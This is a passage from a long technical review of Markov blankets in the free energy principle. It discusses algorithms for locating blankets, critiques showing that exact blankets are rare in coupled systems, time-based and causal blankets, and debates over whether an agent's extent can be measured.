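Beck and Ramstead tried the algorithm on four simulated systems. The first was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging into one end knocks a ball out at the other. For comparison, they applied an older, static method based on the forces between the balls. The static method always found one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were moving, much as the eigenvector picked out the middle of a uniform row.

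The dynamic algorithm found two main solutions for Newton's cradle. In the more common one, the moving balls are the object and the stationary balls are the environment. The boundary consists of balls that briefly move fast during a collision, so it is usually empty. In the other solution, the stationary balls are the boundary, a ball moving on one side is the object, and a ball moving on the other side is the environment. Both solutions match ways people see the cradle, as one pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls, but they differ on which balls belong to the object.

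In the second test, the algorithm received the fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along the fuse, in 200 simulated burns. It labelled the burning zone as the object and the zone's front and back edges as the boundary. When one flame went out, the object label disappeared too. In some runs, the algorithm instead labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object and the region releasing heat as the boundary, but these runs had lower scores.

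This result supports the claim that a flame can have a moving blanket, and the simplicity principle helped to choose between rival blankets. However, the flame's internal variable mainly followed the release of heat, while the environment's variable was the best guide to the flame's position. This fits poorly with the idea that internal states track what lies outside.

The third system, the Lorenz attractor, is a single point that moves chaotically around two loops. The algorithm labelled the point "object" near one loop, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. With only one point, the three labels cannot apply at the same time, so they describe phases of its movement. Beck and Ramstead suggest that the result could represent one object that changes identity as it crosses a boundary.

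The last test used Particle Lenia, an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract or repel one another depending on how far apart they are. The particles start out disordered and form something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. The analysts allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. The five do not all exist at once, because the membrane and the nucleus each count as two objects when their behaviour changes. Eight particles that move around between the membrane and the nucleus also keep changing labels, so the number of particles labelled "nucleus" varies from moment to moment.

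### What the labels leave open

Beck and Ramstead judge these results by whether the labels are sensible and agree with human intuition. They do not score how many parts were labelled correctly, though they could have done so for the fuse. The simulation specifies the temperature at which fuel ignites, and they could have used it to mark the burning zone at each moment.

Intuition is a reasonable test for flames and pendulums, where people largely agree about what they see. It would help less with organisms whose boundaries are disputed, such as the spider and its web, where an algorithm is most needed.

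The zeros in the equations are assumptions too. The algorithm can leave the object without any members, as it did when the flame went out, but it can't detect direct effects between the object and the environment, because the model has no term for them. An analyst could fit a second model without the zeros, and if it scored much better, that would be evidence against the blanket.

With a single object, the equations also keep the same form if the labels "object" and "environment" are swapped. The algorithm can separate the two sides, but the analyst has to decide which one is the flame. This is easy for a flame, but with a parasite and its host, someone interested in agents would need to know more than where the boundary is.

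Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that this version is unreliable for prediction. It treats the effects of nonlinear dynamics as noise, and its labels soon become uninformative without new data. They also accept that a useful label need not have any "metaphysical significance", though anyone who takes blankets to be real boundaries would want more than usefulness.

The table lists the main choices in the three procedures that start from measured or simulated behaviour.

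| Choice | Primordial soup | Brain scan | Changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 128 subsystems | 1,024 signals, one per cluster of voxels | The measurements, and the number of dimensions for each summary variable |
| Time | One window of 256 seconds | All 360 scans together | New labels at every time step |
| Which couplings count | Any influence during the window | Those left after a 32 mm limit and pruning at 20 to 1 | None allowed between object and environment |
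| Number of internal states or objects | Eight internal subsystems | One internal state per particle in the first round | One object, or at most 11 |
| Prior assumptions | The densest cluster is the inside | Two-way, short-range couplings and paired hemispheres | Linear dynamics, few dimensions and gradual changes of label |
| Check on the boundary | None against a known boundary | Rough comparison with anatomy | Human intuition |

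Some of these choices are more arbitrary than others. Short-range coupling in the brain has independent support, but nothing in the soup singles out eight as the number of internal subsystems. The dynamic method leaves less to the analyst than the other two in one respect, because the analyst doesn't have to specify how many parts belong to the object, but it requires stronger assumptions about how the object behaves.

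### The blanket of a cup

A designer may want to influence where the blanket goes. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, treats the surface of a cup as a Markov blanket between the cup's contents and the surroundings. He adapts Beck and Ramstead's algorithm to balance fit to the data against a list of requirements, such as how hot the outside should feel. The algorithm puts more weight on a requirement while the cup fails to meet it.

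Possati simulated a cup as a column of 30 nodes, each with seven measurements, including temperature, heat flow and wall thickness. He applied two sets of requirements to the same data from a double-walled cup whose outside was at about 31 °C. The requirements for an espresso cup include an outside temperature between 40 and 55 °C, and the most common result with them was a blanket of three nodes. The requirements for a travel mug allow 22 to 38 °C, and with them the blanket had 21 nodes.

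Possati meant this experiment to show one kind of blanket working in two ways. He attributes the change in size to requirements strong enough to override moderately informative data. In another experiment, he used data from a single-walled cup and raised the target for the outside temperature in 18 steps from 25 to 80 °C. The blanket had two nodes at every step up to about 76 °C and 11 at 80 °C. When he made the nodes almost indistinguishable, the espresso requirements gave six blanket nodes in all five runs and the travel mug requirements gave three.

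These runs were consistent with one another, but that doesn't show they were accurate. In the last experiment, every run could agree because the requirements determined the result. Possati knew the blanket structure he had used to generate the data, so he could have counted how many nodes the algorithm placed correctly. Instead, he reports how the blankets changed with the requirements, and he describes the experiments as an illustration of the theory, not an empirical validation.

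The simplified program he used also departs from the definition of a blanket. It labels each node by comparing the node's average measurements with each group's average, then adjusts the choice to suit the requirements. This step doesn't check whether the blanket nodes make the inside and outside conditionally independent. Two nodes could both be assigned to the blanket because they were equally warm, even if heat passed from the coffee to the air without going through either.

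## Do coupled physical systems have Markov blankets at all?

Most procedures for finding blankets apply Pearl's rule to the influences between a system's parts. The rule guarantees conditional independence in graphs without loops, but an agent and its surroundings form a loop. In *Life as we know it* Friston assumed that the guarantee still holds for such systems if forces act over short distances. Since 2020 several groups have checked this assumption and found that it fails in most of the systems they studied, at least if conditional independence between the inside and outside has to hold exactly at each moment.

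### Three variables in a row

Suppose that an external state η drives b, and b drives an internal state μ, with no influence in the other direction:

dη/dt = −η + noise

db/dt = −b + η + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + b + noise.

Each variable decays at a rate of 1, and the three noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 2 per unit time. Since η has no direct effect on μ, b looks like a blanket between them.

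To test this, we need the covariances at steady state, where the gains and losses of each covariance balance. For η and b, decay removes twice their covariance per unit time, and the effect of η on b adds the variance of η, which is 1. Their covariance therefore settles at 0.5. The same method gives 0.875 for b and μ, 0.25 for η and μ, and a variance of 1.5 for b. Once we know b's present value, the covariance that remains between η and μ is

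0.25 − (0.5 × 0.875) / 1.5 ≈ −0.042.

If b were a blanket, μ and η would be independent given b's present value. They aren't, because μ also depends on b's recent values. Suppose b is 1 now and μ is unusually high. Then b was probably higher recently and has fallen, and b falls faster when η is low. So μ gives information about η that b's present value doesn't.

The partial correlation of η and μ given b is small here, about −0.04, compared with an ordinary correlation of 0.18. But its magnitude grows quickly as the coupling gets stronger. If η drove b, and b drove μ, three times as strongly, the partial correlation would be about −0.36 and the ordinary one 0.38, so b would hardly screen off η from μ.

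With more variables, the simplest test uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. In a Gaussian system, two variables are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in that inverse is zero. For η and μ in the one-way chain, the entry is about 0.037.

Now suppose each variable decays at a rate of 2 and neighbours influence each other with a strength of 1 in both directions. The covariance of b with each end is 0.5, the variance of b is 1, and the covariance of η and μ is again 0.25. The covariance of η and μ given b is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, so b is an exact blanket in this system. The inverse covariance matrix has 2 on the diagonal, −1 between neighbours and 0 between the two ends. This is the coupling matrix with its signs reversed, so the two ends, which don't influence each other directly, are also independent given b.

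### Two conditions that come apart

Some papers on the free energy principle had defined a blanket by the four missing influences, and others by conditional independence at steady state. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai proved that neither condition implies the other, using systems of four variables, one for each of Friston's groups.

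In one of their examples, every variable decays at a rate of 1, each of the eight permitted influences has a strength of −2/3, and the four forbidden influences are absent. Yet the external and internal states have a partial correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active states. If we fix most of the strengths and vary the rest, this correlation disappears only at a few isolated values.

In the converse example, the permitted influences have a strength of −1/2, and all four forbidden influences are also present, at about −0.08. The inside and outside act directly on each other, but the effects cancel exactly, so the two are independent given the blanket. A researcher who tested only for conditional independence would report a boundary, even though influences cross it in both directions.

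Biehl and colleagues also examined the step from blankets to inference. The 2013 paper contained a lemma that the motion of internal and active states lowers a free energy, in which the internal state encodes a distribution q over external states. They found systems that meet both conditions but have no suitable q, and others in which q exists but can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution. Later versions of the theory avoid these counterexamples by replacing the internal state with the *most likely* internal state given the blanket. But that quantity can be calculated from the blanket alone, so it is unclear why the beliefs should be attributed to the internal states.

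### Friston's reply

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) accepted that neither condition implies the other. They replied that the principle applies only to systems that meet both, and that early papers had not made this explicit. They called the possible gap between q and the correct distribution "unremarkable", since it marks the difference between exact and approximate inference. This left open which systems meet both conditions.

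Their answer depends on how the system circulates. At a steady state, one part of the motion pushes the system towards more probable states and balances the spreading effect of noise. Another part, the solenoidal flow, carries the system around among equally probable states, as a walker might follow a contour line round a hill. For linear systems,

J = (Q − Γ) H,

where J contains the direct influences, Γ the strength of the noise, Q the circulation, and H is the inverse covariance matrix. In the symmetric chain there is no circulation, so J is just −H. In the one-way chain Q isn't zero. It mixes the entries of H, and a zero in J no longer requires a zero in H.

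Friston and colleagues propose that external states may circulate with sensory states, and active states with internal states, but that the two pairs do not circulate with each other. They also require H to link each group only to its neighbours in the order η, s, a, μ. Together, these conditions make the blanket exact. The following system, in which each variable has a noise variance of 2 per unit time, is an example.

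| Rate of change of | Effect of η | Effect of s | Effect of a | Effect of μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External (η) | −3 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Sensory (s) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Active (a) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Internal (μ) | 0 | −1 | 3 | −3 |

All eight permitted influences are present, and the external and internal states are exactly independent given the sensory and active states. So a complete loop of sensing and acting can have a blanket. But if the effect of s on μ were −1.1 instead of −1, the partial correlation between the internal and external states would be about −0.01. Few systems would have exactly the values needed for independence, though many could have values close to them.

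A stricter version of the proposal allows no circulation between any of the four groups. Biehl and colleagues proved that, under a closely related condition, the sensory states can't directly influence the internal ones, and the active states can't directly influence the external ones. Each group then interacts only with its neighbours in a chain, and it is doubtful whether "sensory" and "active" are still the right names. Friston and colleagues think such chains may be common where coupling is short-range. Their picture of a bacillus includes a chain from the medium through the surface and the actin filaments to the interior.

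### How common are the exceptions?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often linear systems with weak coupling would have a blanket. They assumed that all four forbidden influences were missing and calculated the entry of H that links the external and internal states. To second order in the coupling strengths, and for noise of unit strength, it is

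−¼ (C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa),

where C_ηs is the effect of the sensory state on the external one, and the other terms work the same way. The entry is there because each blanket state acts on both sides. If all four effects are 0.1, it is −0.005, which corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.005. It vanishes only if the products are zero or happen to cancel.

So weak coupling gives an approximate blanket, but an exact one needs special values. The exceptions include loops in which influence runs in one direction, from external to sensory to internal to active states and back to external. Even these loops generally fail to produce a blanket when the coupling is stronger. Aguilera and colleagues found that the ban on circulation between groups was even harder to satisfy, because it requires symmetrical influences between them. They consider this unrealistic for organisms, which differ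 from their surroundings partly because the exchanges between the two are asymmetrical. *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) concludes that blankets are "highly unusual" in living systems.

Aguilera and colleagues made a separate objection that applies even when the blanket is exact. The free energy argument uses the *average flow*, which is the average rate at which external states change given the present blanket. But describing an agent that tracks its surroundings requires the rate at which the *most likely external state* changes as the blanket changes. The two rates differ because the average flow leaves out the system's history. In a simulation with couplings of ±0.1, a variable driven by the average flow accumulated random errors and wandered away, while the actual most likely state did not. For weak coupling, the two rates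 agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it. Some later papers claim only that systems perform inference on average, but Aguilera and colleagues reply that one can infer little from this about what any particular system does.

### Do large systems do better?

All these examples have very few variables, whereas an organism has a great many. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, think that size may help. They agree that missing influences don't guarantee a blanket, and they derive an exact condition for Gaussian steady states in linear systems. An external state η and an internal state μ that have no direct influence on each other are independent given everything else if and only if

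Σ Q_ηi H_iμ = 0,

where the sum runs over every variable i except η. It is zero if no variable both circulates with η and depends statistically on μ. When interactions are local, each variable is linked to only a few others, so in a large system such an overlap should be rare.

Suppose each of the two lists has three entries in random positions. With ten variables, the chance that they don't overlap is about 29%. With a hundred it is 91%, and with a thousand it is 99.1%.

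There are two reasons to be cautious about this argument. A blanket needs every external state to be independent of every internal state, and a hundred of each make 10,000 pairs. At 99.1% per pair, we should expect about 90 pairs to fail. The positions also aren't random in a physical system. Two states on either side of a thin membrane have the same neighbours, so overlaps are most likely just where the boundary is supposed to be. Heins and Da Costa leave it open whether real systems are local in the way the argument requires, and call for tests in realistic models. (For nonlinear systems they add the condition that the circulation between two states doesn't depend on any others.)

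A related defence weakens the definition of a blanket. Raja and colleagues had argued in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021) that the free energy principle requires blankets and that some interesting systems lack them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a reply, accepts the logic but denies that those systems lack blankets. It relies on a result about "soft" blankets, which may leak. A "blanket index" measures the distance from a perfect blanket and is zero when nothing leaks. According to this result, the probability of finding a soft blanket between parts of a system approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, in both linear and nonlinear systems.

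Allowing for leaks is reasonable, as it is with Possati's density. But if nearly every large system has a soft blanket, we learn very little about where an agent ends by finding one. An approximate blanket also requires a tolerance for how much dependence to ignore. In the earlier row of twelve coupled units, the size of the group changed with the threshold for ignoring weak influences, and this tolerance could have the same effect.

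### Blankets over time

The one-way chain failed because μ reflects b's past. But if we know b's whole history up to the present, μ is determined except for its own noise, so η gives no further information about it.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, suggests basing the whole theory on paths instead of states. He finds the derivations of Aguilera and colleagues largely correct at the points he discusses, and agrees that the usual state-based formulation is wrong for some simple systems. He conjectures that a path-based one would work much more widely. Beck and Ramstead use paths to define their moving blankets, and state that systems with the right pattern of influences don't generally have a blanket in their steady-state distribution.

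Virgo and colleagues describe the choice as between "time-synchronous" and "time-unrolled" blankets. To unroll a system, we draw a separate node for each variable at each moment, with arrows only from earlier nodes to later ones. The graph has no loops, so Pearl's rule applies again. In the one-way chain, yesterday's η affects today's η directly and also affects μ through earlier values of b, not through today's b.

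Memory is a strong reason to define blankets over histories rather than single moments. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, credit Virgo with noticing that a single-moment blanket rules out memory. If the blanket screens off the inside from the outside, the inside can't share more information with the outside than it shares with the present blanket. When a squirrel has buried a nut in one of eight equally likely places and remembers which, its brain shares three bits of information with the ground outside. While the squirrel is asleep in its nest, its eyes and muscles may carry none of that information. In that case, the squirrel has no exact blanket at that moment, unless we count its memory as part of the blanket. An organism will violate the single-moment definition of its boundary whenever it remembers something that no longer affects its senses or actions.

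Conditioning on histories can also fail to separate η from μ. In the symmetric chain, b was an exact blanket at each moment, but η and μ both drive b. If we know b's whole history, we know roughly how hard the two drove it in total. As in the burglar alarm example, with b as the alarm, learning that η was high then makes it more likely that μ was low.

| System | Covariance of η and μ given b's present value | Covariance given b's whole history |
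|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | −0.042 | 0 |
| Symmetric chain | 0 | −0.025 |

Beck and Ramstead explain why the inside and outside are independent given the blanket's path by treating the blanket as a known force that drives two separate systems. This accounts for the blanket's effect on each side, but not for the evidence its path provides about both sides at once. The explanation works if no single blanket variable responds directly to both sides. Friston's partition ensures this, because only sensory states respond directly to the outside and only active states respond directly to the inside.

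If we accept that condition, the blanket is the history of a boundary rather than a surface at one moment. A cell's blanket would be everything that happened at its membrane, perhaps over hours, and if the cell crawled across a dish, those events would be spread along its track. We could still ask where the membrane is now, but its present state would be only part of the blanket. Including only some of the past also leaves some covariance. In the one-way chain, conditioning on b's value one time unit ago as well as its present value reduces the leftover covariance from −0.042 to about −0.013. How much of the past to include therefore also depends on how much leftover covariance we are willing to tolerate.

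### Causal blankets

Rosas and colleagues also use histories, but they start with two interacting processes, X and Y, such as an agent and its environment, and look for the least information about the past that connects them.

1. Take two possible pasts of X. If they lead to the same predictions about Y's next step, whatever Y's own past has been, put them in the same group.
2. Repeat until every past of X is in a group. The active variable records only which group the actual past belongs to.
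3. Do the same with the pasts of Y and predictions about X. This gives the sensory variable.

The two variables together make up the causal blanket. If X is a thermostat with a million internal configurations, but the room's next temperature depends only on whether the heater is on, the active variable has just two values. The procedure doesn't require a steady state or a choice of which variables count as sensory or active. Rosas and colleagues prove that the result always exists and is unique, apart from relabelling.

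The guarantee helps someone who already knows where the agent ends and wants to know how it interacts with its surroundings. It doesn't help find that boundary, because *every* division of a system into two parts has a causal blanket. The procedure would still succeed if we put the thermostat's left half in X and its right half, together with the room, in Y.

Rosas and colleagues offer a way to compare divisions. A causal blanket accounts for influences from the past of one side to the future of the other, but not for any dependence that remains between the next steps of X and Y once both pasts are known. A power surge that hit the thermostat and the room at once would create such a dependence. So would measurements taken too far apart in time, or a system whose halves are so integrated that neither can be treated separately. The larger the remaining dependence, the worse the description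 of the system as an agent and an environment. A high value could therefore count against a division, but a low value isn't enough to recommend one, since two unrelated objects would score zero.

A causal blanket also has no particular location. Its members are groups of possible histories, such as all the histories that end with the heater on. We can say which device they concern, but they don't form a layer around it, and we can't measure how much space they enclose. Rosas and colleagues add that their theory works in discrete time and isn't yet linked to inference.

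### Spots that divide and die

Most of this dispute concerns systems small enough to solve on paper. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested a much larger, nonlinear system by simulating two chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface. One feeds the reaction and the other speeds up its own production, creating spots that grow, divide, compete for the first chemical and die. The spots look like good candidates for having blankets because they are compact, keep their shape for a while and affect one another only by diffusion.

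Pearson outlined the spots by computer and recorded 96,315 observations of them from 500 moments in one long run. For each observation, he compared the average concentration of the second chemical in the spot's core with the average in a ring just outside. He used the flux as the blanket, meaning the net amount of each chemical crossing the spot's boundary.

The flux didn't screen off the inside. The correlation between core and ring was −0.24 before he allowed for the flux and −0.19 afterwards, so the flux removed only about 38% of the variance they shared. The information shared by core and ring, a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence, rose from 0.075 to 0.130 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) once he allowed for the flux.

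Pearson explains the rise in the same way as the burglar alarm. Flux depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so it is an effect of both. When he used the concentrations at the boundary instead of the flux, the shared information fell, but only by about a fifth.

He then widened the blanket into a band around the spot and measured the dependence between the core and the region just beyond the band. With the flux alone it was 0.173 nats, which differs from the earlier figure because he measured the exterior differently. It fell to 0.092 with a band of 8 pixels, 0.032 with 16 and almost nothing with 24, slightly more than a typical spot's radius of about 21 pixels. The spot's extent therefore varies a great deal with how much remaining dependence we accept.

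| Dependence tolerated | Narrowest band tested that is good enough | Area of spot and band together, compared with the spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 8 pixels | 1.9 times |
| 0.05 nats | 16 pixels | 3.1 times |
| 0.01 nats | 24 pixels | 4.6 times |

Some of the fall may be due to distance, because the exterior that Pearson measured moved outwards as the band grew. His test was also limited because it used averages instead of complete descriptions of each side, covered one moment at a time, and left out the random noise that Friston's theory assumes in the dynamics. A blanket defined over histories might separate the two sides better. But dependence found using averages is hard to dismiss unless the outlines of the spots create it, since full descriptions of the two sides would share at least as much information.

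Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, much as one might hope to see in a living thing, and it closely followed a simple measure of how far a spot's profile was from the average. But the "blanket" in this calculation did not screen off the inside of a spot from the outside, so a free energy that behaves this way isn't evidence that the boundary used to calculate it is real.

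For comparison, he placed discs of the same size in the gaps between spots. These discs also had blankets, and a band of 16 pixels was enough. Diffusion produces screening by a thick band anywhere in the field, so only the 8 additional pixels that the spots required were due to the spots themselves.

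## Can a boundary that depends on the description still measure something?

An agent's blanket could still measure something even if, as critics argue, it depends on the variables and scale an analyst chooses. Many useful measurements depend on such choices. The length of a coastline and the position of a centre of mass both do, though changing the choices affects them very differently.

### A coastline and a centre of mass

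A shorter ruler follows more of a coast's inlets and so gives a greater length. On the Koch curve, a jagged line used as an idealised coast, the length grows by a third each time the ruler shrinks to a third of its size. Such a coast might measure 900 km with a 90 km ruler, 1,200 km with a 30 km ruler and 1,600 km with a 10 km ruler. If a smooth coast measures 1,400 km with all three, the jagged coast is shorter when measured with the 90 km or 30 km ruler, but longer when measured with the 10 km ruler. If the extents of agents behaved like this, an analyst could make either of two agents the larger self by choosing the scale.

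In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson list the solar system's centre of mass among the abstract entities in scientific models. For the Sun and Jupiter alone, it is about 743,000 km from the Sun's centre, slightly above the Sun's surface. Including Saturn moves it to between 333,000 and 1,152,000 km, depending on where the two planets are. So the centre of mass also depends on which bodies an astronomer lists. But once the list includes the four giant planets, adding the Earth moves it by less than 500 km, and the position converges as the list grows. It also doesn't depend on how the bodies are grouped, so an astronomer who replaces Jupiter and its moons with a single mass at their joint centre gets the same answer.

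The definition of a blanket guarantees neither form of stability. In the Gaussian chain, the boundary of X changed from Y to B when the analyst added B to the list. Coarse-graining can also destroy a blanket. B is an exact blanket, but if the analyst records only whether B is above or below its average, X and Y still correlate at about 0.39 within each of the two groups. The boundary in a particular organism might still stabilize as researchers add variables, but they would have to test whether it does.

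### The literalist fallacy

Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson defend realism about the free energy principle, the view that its models can tell us about real features of organisms. Their target is the argument that realism requires literally true descriptions, which scientific models don't provide because they distort what they describe. They reject the claim that realism requires literal truth, and call relying on it the "literalist fallacy". Galileo's models of motion included real projectiles as well as frictionless planes, which don't exist, and physicists still learned about motion from them.

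Bruineberg and colleagues offered theorists a choice between Pearl blankets, which are tools of inference, and Friston blankets, which are supposed to be real boundaries. Kirchhoff and colleagues add a third option, which is to treat the blanket as an abstract entity that represents a real boundary indirectly and approximately. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff defend the same option in their commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper. They can therefore accept that no organism literally contains a blanket. They also accept that a theorist has to interpret some variables as sensory and others as active, but deny that this makes the result arbitrary. Even a scale model of a bridge represents a bridge only because someone interprets it that way.

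The argument refutes the view that an inexact model can't be about the world. But its conclusion is only that realism is "a live and tenable option", which isn't enough to show that a blanket measures anything. One of Kirchhoff and colleagues' own examples, the Carnot engine, is an imaginary heat engine that does provide a standard for measuring real ones. No real engine can match its efficiency. Between a source at 600 K and a sink at 300 K, that efficiency is 1 − 300/600, or 50%, and engineers can measure how far a real engine falls short of it.

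Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, compares the free energy principle to Galileo's law of equal heights. A ball that rolls into a U-shaped cavity climbs back to its starting height if nothing slows it down. An experimenter can polish the track and check whether the ball climbs closer to that height. Leakage in a blanket corresponds to friction on the track, but reducing it doesn't always bring a researcher closer to one particular boundary. In Pearson's simulation, thicker bands around a spot leaked less, so the spot's edge kept moving outwards as he required less leakage. For the ordinary water boatman, two different boundaries leaked nothing. A realist who says that a blanket is approximately right therefore has to say which boundary it approximates.

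### A principle and a particular animal

According to Kirchhoff and colleagues, the philosopher Mel Andrews suggested in 2021 that the free energy principle is a "targetless" model, one that researchers study for its own sake, much like pure mathematics. Kirchhoff and colleagues reply that it is a generalised model, like a model of sexual reproduction that isn't about any particular species.

This disagreement matters less for measurement than for realism. We can't work out how many young a wombat has from a general model of sexual reproduction, and Kirchhoff and colleagues agree that the general principle doesn't refer to any specific system. In their view, it becomes a claim about a particular organism only when a theorist adds an account of the mechanism, such as an active inference model of how a bacterium swims towards food. On either view, we can't work out where the bacterium ends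 from the general formalism alone.

Van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, says theorists are unclear about whether organisms use the models themselves or only scientists do, and argues for treating the models as scientific instruments. On this view, a system only looks as if it minimises free energy. But van Es also writes, in a passage that Kirchhoff and colleagues quote, that the model tracks "certain real statistical relations" between organism and environment. An instrumentalist can therefore try to measure these relations without believing that the organism contains a blanket. For example, they could estimate how much of the dependence between the weather and a person's core temperature is accounted for by skin temperature.

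### Maps of things that make maps

Critics have also accused theorists of confusing the map with the territory, that is, of treating features of a model as features of the system it describes. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reply in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that the free energy principle is about systems that can themselves be described as modelling their surroundings. On their account, it is a theory of inferences about inferences, so using it correctly means keeping the scientist's model separate from the one attributed to the organism. They think rejecting the principle on these grounds is itself a mistake.

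However, Ramstead and colleagues concede that theorists can confuse map and territory in practice. They also accept that the principle has no empirical content of its own, and that explanations depend mostly on the model a researcher specifies for a particular system. This answers the charge against the principle, but each claim about an agent's edge still depends on a particular model, which someone has to test.

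In *The empire strikes back*, a reply to Bruineberg and colleagues that openly adopts instrumentalism, Ramstead (2021) proposes scoring models of an organism's boundary by their evidence, which is the probability a model gives to the data. If twelve sensors recorded the temperature along a strip of tissue, the evidence could favour a boundary after the fourth sensor over one after the sixth. But if one researcher recorded temperatures and another recorded voltages, their models' scores could not be meaningfully compared, because they would be probabilities of different data. Evidence can help researchers choose a boundary once they have chosen the variables, but much of the critics' objection is about how to choose those variables.

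In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston defends descriptions that hold only at one scale. An astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere with a position and a velocity, while someone planning to land there needs to know about the craters. The example works well because both descriptions give the moon the same location. Friston's construction usually gives a different thing at each scale, such as a cell, an organ and an organism. Descriptions at several scales could support a measurement of one agent's extent only if they agreed about where that agent ends.

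### Real relations and real organisms

Structural realists say that a theory can be right about how things are related even if it is wrong about what the things are. Physicists kept Augustin Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light, for example, after they abandoned the ether in which he thought light travelled. This position suits blankets, which consist entirely of statistical relations. But in the same system, X and Y are independent given B and dependent given a rounded B. A structural realist can accept both facts but still needs a reason to say that one of them marks the edge of an agent.

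*A Matter of Time* offers a reason of this kind. It starts from the way an organism produces and repairs its own parts, and uses blankets only afterwards to redescribe the dependencies among them. To count as more than a statistical convenience, a candidate blanket must pass three tests:

- Does the process inside it receive disturbances through structures that measure them?
- Does the process affect the rest of the organism through structures that control something?
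- Does its activity help maintain the processes that maintain it?

An insulin-producing cell in the pancreas would pass because it senses glucose and releases insulin, which helps keep alive the body that feeds the cell. A film of water on a pebble might screen the stone from the dryness of the air, but the pebble doesn't measure or control anything, or help maintain the film.

These tests make the choice of a blanket less arbitrary, but they also determine nearly all of it, and a biologist who could answer them would already know a good deal about where the organism ends. Calculating conditional independence would then mainly reveal influences that the biologist had missed. *A Matter of Time* calls its programme preliminary, and its results for slime moulds, biobots and other cases are predictions that experiments have yet to check.

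### Krakauer and colleagues' individuals

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) approach the same problem without Markov blankets. They define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. They divide the variables into a system S and an environment E, and distinguish three forms of individuality.

| Form | Quantity | What it measures |
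|---|---|---|
| Organismal | I(Sₜ ; Sₜ₊₁) | What the system's present state reveals about its next state |
| Colonial | I(Sₜ ; Sₜ₊₁ \| Eₜ) | What the system's present state adds for someone who knows the environment |
| Driven | I(Eₜ ; Sₜ₊₁ \| Sₜ) | What the environment adds for someone who knows the system |

Suppose the air is warm half the time and cold half the time, and has a 90% chance of staying the same from one hour to the next. A shallow puddle always has the temperature that the air had an hour earlier. Because the air's temperature tends to persist, the puddle's present state gives 0.53 bits of information about its next state, so the puddle has some organismal individuality. Its colonial individuality is zero, because someone who knows the air's present temperature learns nothing more about the puddle's next state from its present one. Its driven individuality is 0.47 bits.

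The definition doesn't require a membrane, or even parts that stay together. Krakauer and colleagues want it to cover ant colonies split into separate groups, microbial mats, and cultural and technological systems. A virus could count too, although the host cell supplies most of what it needs to reproduce. Individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals.

The measure also depends explicitly on the description. Researchers choose what to measure and pass the measurements through coarse-graining "filters", only some of which reveal a pattern. Krakauer and colleagues compare this to seeing in infrared what is invisible in ordinary light. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, an earlier version of the paper, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) called the resulting boundaries "provisional" and argued that spurious groupings would fail to carry information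 forward. There are many groupings to try. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* gives 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is 1,022 for ten variables and over a million for twenty. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) notes that relabelling a system's states doesn't change the measure, but choosing other variables does.

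A graded score suits boundaries that leak, but the organismal score has two drawbacks as a measure of an agent's extent. Adding variables to the system can never lower it, so the largest system always scores at least as high as any other unless researchers correct for size. The score also rises with persistence, which can reflect a lack of control. If a boulder's temperature correlates at 0.95 from one hour to the next, each reading gives about 1.7 bits of information about the next (assuming the temperatures are Gaussian). A person's body corrects most departures from its normal temperature, so the correlation might be only 0.1, which gives less than 0.01 bits. The person would score far higher on other variables, such as the contents of their memory, so the comparison depends on which variables a researcher includes.

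### Groups of species

In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to a computer model of evolution. The model has 1,024 possible species, and the fitness of each depends on the populations of the species it interacts with. They ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations at each of several mutation rates. They then compared groups of different sizes, dividing each group's score by its number of species.

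At mutation rates up to 0.03, groups of five or six species had the highest scores. At 0.04, groups of three scored highest, and slightly above that, single species did. Beyond about 0.05, there were no stable populations to score. Rajpal and colleagues also found groups that outscored single species when they used other measures of individuality, which take the environment into account.

In Rajpal and colleagues' model ecosystem, the size at which groups persist best stayed nearly the same across mutation rates from 0.005 to 0.03, which is some evidence that it reflects the ecosystem. But the variables were always the populations of species, and the best size depends on dividing by the size of the group. Finding that size is also different from determining which species belong to a given group.

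### What would make extent a measurement?

Someone who wants to use a blanket to measure an agent's extent could meet the critics' objection by showing three things.

**Different reasonable sets of variables give roughly the same boundary.** If one researcher records voltages in a tissue and another records calcium levels, their blankets should enclose mostly the same cells. Two random sets of 20 cells out of 100 share four on average, so if each blanket encloses 20 of 100 cells, they would need to share many more than four to rule out chance as a likely explanation.

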